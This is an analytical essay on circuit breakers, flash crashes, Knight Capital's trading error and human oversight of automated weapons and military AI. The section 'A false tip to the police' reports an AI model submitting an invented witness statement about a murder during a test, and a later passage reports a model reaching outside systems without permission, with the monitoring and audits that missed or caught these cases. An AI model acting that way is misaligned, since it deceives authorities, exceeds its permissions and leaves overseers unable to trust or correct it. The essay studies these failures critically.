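On 24 August 2015 American shares opened about 5 per cent lower after heavy falls in China. SEC staff later counted 1,278 pauses in 471 stocks and funds that day. Many were in exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares and trade like a single share. Professional traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its basket, but many stopped trading because they could not tell what a fund was worth when some of its shares were paused or not yet open. Some funds fell by a third while the shares they held fell far less. Pausing one security can protect its price but also deprive traders in another of information they need.

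The market-wide breaker has stopped trading much less often. Moomoo's *What is Circuit Breakers?* lists one halt before 2020, in October 1997, and four in March 2020, all at level 1, as the covid-19 pandemic spread. On 9, 12 and 16 March the market reached the 7 per cent limit within minutes of opening and closed 7.6, 9.5 and 12 per cent down. On 18 March the halt came in the early afternoon, and the market closed about 5 per cent down.

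No pause could remove the cause of the 2020 falls, because companies really were worth less than investors had thought. In 2010, by contrast, no news had justified the size of the fall, so there was an earlier level for prices to return to. MIT Sloan reports that Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, asked whether it was necessary to pause the market so often in 2020 "when it was going through a major fundamental shock". One could reply that a 15-minute halt in a real crisis does little harm and may prevent mistakes. But the closing prices provide no evidence that the halts reduced the total fall, and there is no record of how prices would have moved without them.

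### The magnet effect

Chen's larger worry is that a circuit breaker may cause the price fall that triggers it. In an invented example, a trader can sell now at a loss of 0.3 per cent or risk being locked in by a halt, which would cost 2 per cent. Selling is worthwhile if the chance of a halt is above 15 per cent. The sale pushes the price closer to the limit, which makes a halt more likely and gives the next trader a reason to sell. Economists call this the magnet effect. It should be strongest close to the limit, where a halt is most likely.

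*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models a market with and without a circuit breaker. The more optimistic investors borrow money to hold more shares. Borrowers cannot sell to limit their losses while the market is closed, so the optimists have to reduce their borrowing before the halt begins. The price at the halt must therefore be low enough that the pessimists are willing to hold the shares. As the halt approaches, prices swing more violently and trading surges, which makes the halt more likely.

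In their working paper, Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017) found that a circuit breaker lowers the price and makes it more likely to reach the limit that triggers the breaker. According to the abstract of a later draft, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Are “circuit breakers” overrated?* (2023), a breaker harms investors as a whole when they trade mainly to share risk, because it interrupts useful trades, but it may help them when they trade mainly on mistaken beliefs.

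On 4 January 2016, China introduced a breaker that stopped all share trading for 15 minutes if the main index fell 5 per cent, and for the rest of the day if it fell 7 per cent. The index hit both limits that day and again on 7 January. On the 7th, it hit the second limit within about two minutes of reopening, and investors had traded for less than a quarter of an hour in total. The regulator withdrew the breaker that evening.

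*Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the halts failed to stabilise the market, delayed the adjustment of prices to new information and contributed to volatility. With only two percentage points between the limits, anyone who wanted to sell after the first halt had reason to rush, because the second might be minutes away. The American limits are six and seven points apart, and none of the halts in March 2020 led to a second one on the same day.

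Still, sellers in China had other reasons to hurry, including a weakening economy and currency. The index fell by another 5 per cent on 11 January and 6 per cent on 26 January, when no breaker was in force. Prices also fall quickly towards a limit in an ordinary panic, which makes the magnet effect difficult to separate from one.

Several studies have tried to test this. Chen and colleagues report that American data support their model. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) examined stocks that hit their individual price ceilings during the market's collapse. On one measure, the pull of the ceiling was six times as strong when the index was within 3 per cent of the breaker's limit. Because this result compares stocks at different distances from the breaker, it is better evidence of the mechanism than a chart of a crash. But few stocks rise to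 their ceiling while the market is collapsing, so the sample was small and unusual.

The American trading halt of 27 October 1997 also seems to show the effect. Exchanges stopped trading for half an hour when the Dow was down 350 points. After they reopened, the Dow fell another 200 points in under 25 minutes, which closed the market for the day.

According to *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, a halt triggered by the price's volatility has a weaker magnet effect than one triggered by its level. This result is so far theoretical, but it seems plausible because traders can easily see how far the price is from a fixed level, while a measure of volatility is harder to trade ahead of.

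### A crash without a common halt

Cryptocurrencies trade day and night on dozens of platforms in different countries, and no authority can halt trading on all of them. On 10 October 2025 President Trump announced an additional 100 per cent tariff on Chinese goods. Bitcoin fell from about $122,000 to about $105,000 that day, and many smaller currencies briefly lost more than half their value. The data firm CoinGlass counted more than $19 billion in forced closures of traders' positions within 24 hours, affecting 1.6 million traders.

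Most of this was automatic. Someone who puts in $1,000 and borrows $9,000 to buy bitcoin loses the whole $1,000 if the price falls by 10 per cent. To protect the loan, the platform sells the bitcoin shortly before that point without asking the borrower. The sale lowers the price, which brings the next borrower to the same point. When losing traders didn't have enough money to cover their losses, some platforms also closed the positions of traders who had been winning.

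Bitcoin was back above $110,000 within about a day. A market can therefore recover part of a sudden fall without a halt, which is another reason not to attribute the 2010 recovery entirely to the pause. Bitcoin's recovery did not help the borrowers, who no longer owned the coins. A pause of a few minutes might have let some of them add money and keep their positions, but it might also have left them deeper in debt if the price had kept falling while they were unable to sell. If only one platform had paused, traders could have sold on the others.

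### From flash crash to flash war

Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, is the best-known advocate of the idea that armed forces face a danger similar to flash crashes. In Foreign Policy (2018), he wrote that regulators manage flash crashes with circuit breakers but that "battlefields lack these fail-safes", so a "flash war" would be far worse. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he described a flash war as a series of interactions so fast that humans would struggle to control the escalation. Altmann and Sauer's drone swarm scenario is one example of the same concern.

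The comparison assumes that machines which behave acceptably alone can do harm together, and the market evidence for this is good. Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders responded to prices during the crash in the same way as on the three days before it. Their programs did not have to malfunction, so testing each one separately would not have revealed the danger. But the crash also depended on a $4 billion sale, which a fund had ordered for its own reasons. The study describes how a market reacted to that sale and does not show that machines can start a crash without such a sale.

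Scharre's analogy also assumes that war will move too fast for people. Machines trade in thousandths of a second, but ships, aircraft and missiles have to cover distance. In Rodriguez's summary of the *80,000 Hours* interview, logistics constrain physical warfare, while cyberwarfare already moves at machine speed. The analogy therefore fits cyberattacks, and drones or ships within range of each other, better than it fits a war between armies that need days to move.

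Prices also have a source of recovery that wars lack. When a good company's shares fall to half their value, investors can make money by buying them, which pushes the price back up, but a navy that loses half its ships gives its opponent a reason to attack the rest. Forces such as fear and exhaustion may restrain a war, but they work through people and take time. If the recovery of 2010 came mainly from bargain hunters who returned after five seconds, a five-second pause between two fleets would lack the main cause of that recovery.

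Everyone in the market sees the same price within a fraction of a second, and the exchange can specify to the cent the price that triggers a pause. Opposing armed forces, by contrast, see different radar pictures, hide their losses, disagree about who fired first, and may not even agree that an action was hostile.

An exchange can also impose a halt on all traders, at least for orders on that exchange. No institution can impose one on two states at war. The crypto crash is the closer parallel to war, because each platform could stop only its own customers.

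### Circuit breakers for armed forces

According to Rodriguez, Scharre considers a complete ban on autonomous weapons unrealistic and circuit breakers vital. Kyle Brown, a US Army officer, and his colleagues Julian Gould and Jesse Hamilton offer a more detailed plan in the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war*. They argue that human oversight alone may only delay escalation, and that something has to stop the machines on all sides.

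The proposed "escalation metric" would combine measures such as growth in the number of combatants, the spread of fighting to new fronts and the variety of weapons in use. International treaties would require every military AI system to contain a circuit breaker tied to this metric. If the metric rose too quickly, autonomous weapons and the AI systems that advise commanders would pause or scale back their attacks. Sensors and intelligence systems would keep working so that commanders could use the pause to find out what was happening.

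Brown and colleagues rely rather heavily on the flash crash. They write that the Dow fell by over 9 per cent in five minutes, but in the regulators' account, which Aldrich and colleagues quote, the broad market fell 5 to 6 per cent in those minutes. The fall reached 9 to 10 per cent only with the day's earlier losses included. Brown and colleagues also acknowledge the main obstacle: the stock exchange controls its circuit breaker, but combat has no central authority.

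Their metric would have trouble with the case they fear, because two swarms could destroy each other in seconds without adding a combatant, a front or a new type of weapon. In the ten-step exchange between two navies described earlier, the machines reach the last step in 20 seconds, so a metric updated every minute would be too slow. A faster metric would have to rely on the weapons' own sensors. An error like the one that made a Patriot system mistake a Tornado jet for a missile could then trigger the breaker or keep it from triggering.

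It is also unclear who would trigger the pause. If each side's weapons calculate the metric from their own side's data, one side may stop while the other keeps firing. If an international body calculates it, both armies have to send that body live information about their forces during a battle and trust it not to leak. If commanders trigger the pause themselves, the breaker becomes a human veto again, with the limits on time and attention that it was supposed to overcome.

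Brown and colleagues cite the body that polices the ban on chemical weapons as a precedent for cooperation. The precedent is encouraging in some ways, but compliance would be harder to verify for circuit breakers in software than for nerve gas shells, which inspectors can count and destroy. A government could remove a breaker the day after an inspection, and might be tempted to do so once it expected a war.

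They also accept that an aggressor could achieve its aims while staying below the limit, and that a pause may lead to some tactical defeats for the defender. The magnet effect suggests another problem, which they do not discuss. If both sides know that a ceasefire will begin at a certain level of violence, each has a reason to seize as much as it can just before that level is reached. Traders rush because they fear being locked in with their shares, whereas an army might rush because the pause would lock in its gains. A military breaker with a published limit could therefore speed up escalation just before the halt, although nobody has tested this.

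A state can limit its own machines without anyone else's agreement. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* tests a small-scale version, in which each trading agent may hold only 300 shares and must stop after losing 3 per cent of a full position. The check uses prices from the broker and not any text the AI model has read, so a false headline cannot prevent the stop. Scharre describes military examples in CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026). The cyber weapon Stuxnet spread from Iran to computers in 150 countries, but its designers had built in safeguards that kept it from doing damage there. The Russian worm NotPetya had no such safeguards and caused $10 billion in damage worldwide.

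The US military also stopped one of its own systems in 2003. Scharre writes that after the second Patriot shootdown, it in effect took the Patriot out of action for the rest of the invasion of Iraq. People ordered this halt after two fatal mistakes, and they didn't need Iraq's agreement. The military could accept the risk because Iraq was firing few missiles. Against an enemy firing hundreds, the same order would have left the troops without their main defence.

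## Audit after the fact and what can be undone

The Patriot had already killed three people when it was ordered out of action, though the order may have saved others. An audit design works in much the same way. The machine acts without waiting for approval and people review its actions afterwards, so the ten-step exchange between two navies still takes 20 seconds. The reviewers may be able to reverse some of the effects, and they can correct the system before it runs again. Designers and operators may also be more careful if they know somebody will check.

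The value of a correction depends on how quickly it comes and how often the system runs. Suppose a fault causes one harmful action in every 1,000 runs, and the system runs 100 times a day. Reviewers who take 70 days to find the fault should expect about seven harmful actions before they find it, while reviewers who take ten days should expect one. Faster auditing reduces the repeats but doesn't help the first victim. A company that runs the same software every day therefore gains a lot from faster auditing, but two navies in a crisis may gain nothing, because the first run could start a war.

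### Four questions about reversibility

Some effects cannot be cancelled at all. An exchange can delete a trade because it is an entry in two firms' accounts, but nobody can bring back a dead sailor.

Whether an action can be undone depends partly on whether anyone has authority over both parties. An exchange can make a buyer return shares and a seller return money because both accepted its rules when they joined. No one has that authority over two opposing navies, so a navy that fires by mistake can only ask the other side to treat the shot as a mistake.

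An audit that takes an hour to find an error is quick by human standards, but at two seconds a move, a pair of machines can make 1,800 moves in that time.

The last question is whether other people have already reacted in ways that can't be undone. The buyer may have sold the shares to someone else, and the other navy may have fired back. Delay makes such reactions more likely, but acting quickly may not prevent them, because others can respond within seconds. A bad answer to any one of the four questions can be enough to make an action irreversible.

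### The cancelled trades of May 2010

The trades that exchanges cancelled after the flash crash were about as easy to reverse as a machine's mistakes ever are. They existed only as records. Anyone could see without an investigation that one cent was too low a price for a share in Accenture. The exchanges and FINRA, the brokers' regulator, had authority over both buyers and sellers, and they agreed on the cancellations after the market closed. The 20,000-odd cancelled trades were in over 300 securities, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. About two-thirds of the securities with questionable prices were exchange-traded funds and notes, according to Kiplinger's *Will Flash Crash Trades Stand?*

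The hard part was deciding which trades counted as mistakes. The cutoff for cancelling a trade was 60 per cent from the price at 2:40. If a share had traded at $40 then, an investor who sold it at $15.90 during the crash got it back. An investor who sold at $16.10 did not, and was $23.90 a share worse off. More than 98 per cent of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 changed hands within 10 per cent of their earlier price. But investors traded about two billion shares in that time, so as many as 40 million could have changed hands at prices further away. Many of those trades were between 10 and 60 per cent from the earlier price, so they stood.

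The blog Remmers Report (2010), relaying Reuters, described investors who were furious that their automatic sell orders had gone through at terrible prices and would not be cancelled. Buyers whose trades the exchanges had cancelled complained that they were being punished for stepping in to support a falling market.

The buyers had a reasonable objection, and not only on grounds of fairness. Suppose a firm bought 1,000 shares at $15 during the crash and sold them at $38 a few minutes later, gaining $23,000. If the exchange cancels only the purchase, the firm has sold 1,000 shares it never had. It must buy them at $40, and the gain becomes a loss of $2,000. FOW reports that trading firms told the regulators they had considered this danger when deciding whether to keep trading during the crash. So the prospect of a review afterwards may have driven away buyers when they were most needed. Audit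 normally doesn't affect the current run, but here it may have made the run worse. The size of the effect is unknown, since the firms also worried about bad data, their own losses and a disaster they hadn't heard of yet.

Part of the trouble was uncertainty about the rule. Under rules that the SEC (2009) had approved the year before, an exchange could consider breaking a trade if the price was more than 10 per cent from the last sale for a stock under $25, 5 per cent for one between $25 and $50, and 3 per cent for one above $50. It generally had to begin a review within 30 minutes of the trade and finish within another 30. But these percentages only determined when an exchange was allowed to act. Nobody trading at 2:45 could have known that the threshold would be 60 per cent, because the exchanges had not yet set it.

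In September 2010 the SEC approved clearer rules, which the exchanges had proposed partly to "curtail their discretion", in the words of an SEC notice (SEC, 2010). A cutoff fixed in advance is just as arbitrary as one that officials choose afterwards, but traders can take it into account before they trade.

### Knight Capital

A different kind of error tested the new rules on 1 August 2012. Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in American shares, used a program to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to the exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what went wrong.

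The program ran on eight servers. In the days before, a technician had copied new code to seven of them and missed the eighth, which still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a switch that had once turned on the old function. In 2005, Knight had also moved the counter that the function used to detect when an order was complete, and had never retested the function. When customers' orders reached the eighth server that morning, it kept sending trades for orders that were already filled.

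Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades in 45 minutes, or about 1,500 a second. It ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it would have to buy back. Getting out of these positions cost it more than $460 million.

People at Knight had several chances to stop this. Starting at about 8:01 a.m., almost an hour and a half before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that named the program and the error. But Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Once trading began, senior employees saw on a screen that a large position was growing in an account with a $2 million limit. If Knight's positions had grown at an even pace, they would have passed that limit in about a second. The screen did not show the limit, sound an alarm or let anyone stop the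 orders, and its figures lagged when trading was heavy.

Then the technicians, who had misunderstood the fault, removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. This switched on the old function there as well, so their intervention during the run multiplied the bad orders.

An audit could do little about the trades. The exchanges knew of the problem the same morning and had authority over everyone involved, but for an event affecting so many stocks, the new rules allowed them to cancel trades only if the price was at least 30 per cent away from normal. The New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in six stocks. According to the SEC, Knight had traded in 154 stocks, and the prices of 37 had moved by more than 10 per cent.

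A rule that tests only the price could catch the obvious errors of 2010, but not most of Knight's trades, which took place at fairly ordinary-looking prices even though the firm should not have made them at all. There was also a reason to let those trades stand, because the other parties had bought and sold in good faith and many would have traded again since. Cancelling everything would have moved the loss from Knight to thousands of investors who had no part in the error.

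Reviewers could still help prevent the next error, and Knight already had one to learn from. In October 2011 one of its trading desks ran a weekend test, then mistakenly used the test data to quote prices on Monday morning and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight restricted that system to market hours, made it stop quoting after its first trade and added an item about test data to a checklist. These were reasonable repairs, but according to the SEC, Knight did not ask more broadly whether it could stop bad orders from any of its systems, whatever the cause. Asking that question leads to an automatic limit on the firm's total position, which would have halted the orders of August 2012 without anyone having to understand them.

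The case also suggests that fines may do little to deter such errors. The Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reports that Knight was fined $12 million, less than 3 per cent of what it had already lost, and that the losses had pushed it to the edge of bankruptcy. The danger of ruin was a far stronger incentive than any fine, yet Knight skipped a simple second check of its servers that the SEC thought could have prevented the whole event. Knight's managers apparently didn't know they were taking the risk, and a penalty deters only people who have some idea of what they are risking. The fine and the published order may well have taught other firms more than they taught Knight.

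### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, an AI model made by Anthropic, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a real unsolved murder. Anthropic was running an automated test in which the model had to invent tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page had a form for tips about the murder. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" in the area, although the page contained no description of the killer.

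The instructions forbade the model to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy things or submit anything destructive, but they "did not rule out form submissions", according to Anthropic's report, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). This is a common weakness of pre-delegation, because whoever writes the permission has to think of the harmful cases in advance. Submitting a form can be harmless, but it can also mean giving a false witness statement.

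Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model had sent it, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The company told the police nine days later. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

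No authority oversaw both organisations as an exchange oversees a buyer and a seller. Anthropic had the log but couldn't withdraw the tip from the police's records, and the police had no reason to suspect where it came from. Reversing the tip therefore depended on Anthropic noticing it and then choosing to tell the police.

Almost nothing needed reversing, because nobody had acted on the tip. If a detective had read it on 19 July, the police could have spent weeks looking for the witness and questioning people who lived on the street, and the victim's family might have heard that there was a new lead. Deleting the tip in October would have undone none of that. The spam marking did more to keep the error harmless than either organisation's reviewers did. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) puts the tip among several kinds of unintended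 behaviour that had "minimal real-world impact". That is a fair description of the outcome, but it is little guide to how much harm a similar tip could do if the police took it seriously.

The audit led Anthropic to cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour, and to begin changing how it trains its models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* also describes an automatic check that blocks a model's attempt to break out of a test before the action runs. This is a veto, but a machine exercises it rather than a person. The check might not have stopped the tip, since the model had not broken out of anything.

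A search of the record can miss errors. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for cases in which Claude had reached real outside systems without permission, and found three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. The company came across these transcripts in August while collecting material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

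A first automatic pass over those transcripts picked out 9.2 million for Claude to read more closely. A person who spent one minute on each would have needed about 77 working years. Machines therefore do most of the auditing at this scale, and the reviewing model may share blind spots with the model it reviews. It is encouraging that the missing transcripts turned up because Anthropic was preparing to show its records to an outside group, METR.

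### When the effect is a death

No audit can reverse the physical effect of a lethal strike, but the political effect depends partly on whether the victims' government believes the strike was deliberate. It may retaliate if it does, or demand an apology and compensation if it believes the strike was an accident. The government that fired may be able to repair most of the damage to relations if it can persuade the victims' government that the strike was a mistake.

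In May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The United States said it had mistaken the building for a Yugoslav arms agency. President Clinton apologised, but crowds in China attacked American diplomatic buildings and the Chinese government suspended military contacts. The United States paid $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the dead, and later agreed to pay $28 million for damage to the building. By November the two countries had signed the trade agreement that opened the way for China to join the World Trade Organization.

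Things went worse after the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. President Reagan expressed deep regret and called it an accident, while Iran called it a deliberate crime and took the United States to the International Court of Justice. In 1996 the United States settled the case by agreeing to pay the victims' families $61.8 million, without admitting legal liability. The settlement did little for relations between the two countries, which had many other reasons to be hostile.

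The Chinese government publicly called the American explanation unconvincing, so belief probably doesn't explain why China and Iran responded differently. China had strong reasons to repair relations anyway, including the trade agreement. A government can apparently treat a strike as an accident without quite believing it was one, if it wants badly enough to avoid a conflict. Belief probably matters more when the two sides are already close to war and have less to gain from pretending.

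An apology is weak evidence of an accident, because a government that had attacked on purpose might apologise too. Suppose the other side thinks at first that an accident and an attack are equally likely. It expects a government that made a mistake to apologise 95 per cent of the time and one that attacked deliberately to do so 80 per cent of the time. After an apology, the chance of an accident rises only from 50 to 54 per cent:

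0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80) ≈ 0.54

Now suppose that the government also opens the weapon's records to the other side's investigators. Perhaps half of governments that had made a mistake would do this, but only one in 20 of those that had attacked deliberately. The chance of an accident rises to 91 per cent:

0.50 / (0.50 + 0.05) ≈ 0.91

The percentages are invented, but they show why a log that outsiders can check may be worth more than a sincere apology. Britain, for instance, ran its own inquiry into the Patriot that shot down its Tornado, even though it had no reason to suspect its ally.

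In *How Humans Judge Machines* (2021), César Hidalgo and colleagues gave Americans dozens of short stories in which either a person or a machine did the same thing. People tended to judge the person by their intentions and the machine by the result, and they were often harsher on the machine when the harm was accidental. If foreign governments react the same way, "the machine did it" is a poor excuse for an accident, because a lack of bad intent excuses a machine less than it excuses a person.

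Blaming the machine may not absolve its owners. In James Igoe Walsh's survey experiment, *Political Accountability and Autonomous Weapons* (2015), Americans still held political and military leaders responsible for a failed military operation when the weapon was autonomous, and they also blamed the weapon's designers and programmers.

A human veto point could shift the blame again. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues asked people about crashes of cars in which a human and a machine shared control. When only one had made a mistake, people blamed that one more, whether it was the human or the machine. When both had, people blamed the human more. An officer who approves a bad shot, or fails to stop one, is in a similar position to the driver. A government that had promised human control over its weapons may therefore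 find it harder to explain a strike as a technical fault, because the other side can ask why the officer let it happen.

These participants were judging strangers in a story. None belonged to a government whose citizens had just died, and none had to decide whether a second strike was coming. A wargame can get somewhat closer to that decision, and the Stanford game included a scripted misfire for this purpose.

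In a real crisis, the government that fired would have to hand over its evidence within hours, before the other side responded. It would need to have kept records that it could not have altered. A possible enemy could also learn from those records how the weapon picks its targets and how to deceive it, so a navy would have a strong reason to keep them secret even when they would prove its innocence.

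## Which decision the human checks

Approval, monitoring and audit determine when a person can intervene, but not which decision that person examines. Evidence that a strike would be a mistake often exists before anyone fires, but the officer who can refuse the final order may never see it, because the mistake is in a file that someone else compiled years earlier.

In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided the work that a machine can take over from a person into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. On the warship, the radar gathers echoes, the software works out that they come from a missile and recommends firing, and the gun fires. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. They could automate the first three, for example,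 and leave firing to an officer.

That officer can refuse to fire but cannot check whether the screen is accurate. If the screen shows an incoming missile both when there is one and when the software has misread an airliner, an officer who relies only on the screen is equally likely to refuse in both cases. Such refusals may slow an exchange of fire, but they don't selectively prevent mistakes.

Parasuraman and colleagues advised against heavily automating the choice of action where a wrong choice would be dangerous. They were more willing to automate the gathering and analysis of information, as long as the machine was reliable. Military software now often works roughly this way, with machines sorting the information and people choosing what to do. In the podcast episode *Nuclear Weapons in the Age of AI, with Joshua Keating* (Anderson, Keating and Patja, 2026), Keating asks what a human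 in the loop is worth "if the human is getting all their information from AI". The weak point in Parasuraman and colleagues' advice is the condition that the machine be reliable, because somebody has to notice when it is wrong.

### A Chinese ship and its cargo

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East. According to an intelligence report, it was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN in September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

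Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, summarises CNN's account of the error. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI to help write up the answer in the usual report format, so it looked like any other report when it circulated in the military.

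A chatbot's mistake led U.S. commanders to plan the interception of a Chinese ship, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* (2026). Military aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were getting ready to board when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, found the mistake and called off the operation.

This account comes from four people whom CNN did not name, and not all of them confirmed every detail. In the passage that Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reproduces, two of them described the preparations to board. One of those two and another source said that planes were in the air. Only one source called the intelligence report "entirely false" and said that it "almost started a war", which is a guess about how China would have reacted. The Pentagon did not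 respond to CNN, and Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, did not immediately answer a request for comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. Keating adds that it remains unclear exactly how the analyst used AI to reach the conclusion and how officials discovered the error.

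If the account is right, the mistake arose in the analysis, and the decisions that followed were fairly reasonable for people who believed the report. A commander who reviewed only the decision to intercept a ship full of nuclear weapons components would have had good reason to approve it. Officials stopped the operation during its last stage, but they succeeded because they went back and examined the analysis.

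### Whether slowness saved the operation

A cargo ship at 14 knots covers about 26 kilometres in an hour. Aircraft can track it, and whatever is in its hold will probably still be there tomorrow. Waiting an hour to check a report therefore does little harm, and the aircraft can turn back at any point until someone boards the ship. A warship's gun crew with five seconds to act could not have opened the original intelligence, let alone traced a sentence in it to a chatbot.

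So the slowness of boarding was probably necessary for the check to work, but it can't be the whole explanation, because it also gave everyone who handled the report time to question it, and apparently nobody did until just before the operation. Perhaps the prospect of sending armed people onto a nuclear power's ship made officials check the report more carefully. In the podcast, Anderson suggests something similar about nuclear alarms, where people may have hesitated because the stakes were so high. CNN's account has no timeline, so we can't tell whether the officials had days or minutes to spare, and we can't separate the effects of time and fear from one case.

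We also can't infer from one success how often late checks work. The Maritime Executive reports that, according to CNN's sources, comparable errors had happened before, but the sources didn't say how many of them people caught in time. The military may never learn of an error that a late check misses.

### Alarms that people doubted

On the night of 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning centre near Moscow. The computer reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. In fact the satellites had picked up sunlight reflecting off clouds.

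Petrov reasoned that a real attack would begin with hundreds of missiles, not five. He also knew the satellite system was new, and radar operators told him they saw nothing. Keating writes that Petrov decided not to alert his superiors, while Petrov recalled telephoning them to report a malfunction. Either way, he did not pass on a warning of an attack. He later said he had been far from certain.

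Petrov checked the analysis before anyone had to choose an action. If he had confirmed the alarm, Soviet leaders would have received a warning backed by their own early-warning service, with only minutes to respond. They might still have waited for confirmation, so it is hard to know how close the world came to war. The radar evidence also became stronger as he waited. Ground radars cannot see a missile below the horizon, so an empty screen is strong evidence against an attack only after the missiles should have appeared.

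An American false alarm did travel upward, but Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, caught it before it reached the president. Anderson and colleagues recall that he learned by telephone one night that Soviet submarines had apparently launched missiles, and that he waited before waking Carter. According to Robert Gates's memoir *From the Shadows* (1996), Brzezinski was a minute away from calling Carter when his assistant rang again to say that other warning systems showed no launches.

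Petrov and Brzezinski were at opposite ends of the chain, but both had some evidence that did not come from the system that raised the alarm. Both are remembered because their doubts turned out to be right, so we can't tell from their cases how often an ordinary officer would have doubted the same warning. In simulators, nearly all pilots shut down a healthy engine because of a false fire warning.

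### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit an elementary school in Minab. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, puts the death toll at more than 150, including at least 123 children. A UN mission reported 157 deaths and cited grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

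Most of the public information about the cause comes from Bloomberg, which cited officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. Investigators found that flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI all contributed, so Erfan's headline exaggerates AI's share. 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of the American reporting, gives more of the history. American intelligence had identified the site as a military facility years earlier. Commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. American analysts noticed the change in 2019, but recorded it in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database.

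These analysts checked early and reached the right answer, but they had no veto because nothing they wrote could change the record that targeting staff would use seven years later.

The Maven Smart System, an AI system made by the software company Palantir, analyses data from satellites, drones, sensors and intelligence reports to identify possible targets. It supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026). Some staff at Central Command had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information about targets, but a Palantir spokesperson said that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence.

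Bloomberg also reported that Maven recommended the site as a target, EconoTimes notes. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believes a human made the final decision. He is probably right, but the inquiry remains unpublished. Nobody outside the military knows what the person who approved the strike saw, how long they looked, or whether the screen showed how old the record was. The American military had not officially accepted responsibility by late September, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026).

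We also don't know whether people working without AI would have caught the error, and one precedent suggests they might not have. No AI was involved when an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. The American government later explained that the embassy had moved three years earlier and that the databases meant to catch such mistakes still had its old location. Planners checked the target against those databases and found no problem. Anderson and colleagues also discuss Minab, and Keating says there that the outdated information matters more than which AI system the military used.

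AI may still have made the error more likely to get through by raising the number of targets. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which is about one every 86 seconds. It cites former officials who think that the software mostly did what its makers had programmed it to do and that people may be unable to keep up. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that critics made a similar point at a hearing in Washington in September.

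But 86 seconds was the interval between strikes, not the time anyone had to check a target. Planners had presumably chosen most of the first day's targets before the war began. Spending ten minutes comparing each of 1,000 sites with recent satellite images would take 167 hours, or one working day for about 21 people. The evidence at Minab had been available since 2018, so the military had about eight years to correct the record, compared with perhaps an hour or two to divert a missile in flight.

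### Early checks and late checks

The best argument for checking early is that an error becomes more credible as people pass it on. The chatbot's answer about the cargo was at first only text on one analyst's screen. It then became a formal report, which became the basis of a commander's plan, and aircraft took off because of that plan. At each step, readers had less information about where the claim came from and more signs that other people believed it. The aircraft were in the air only because nobody had checked the report, but an officer who joined at the end might well have taken them as evidence that somebody had.

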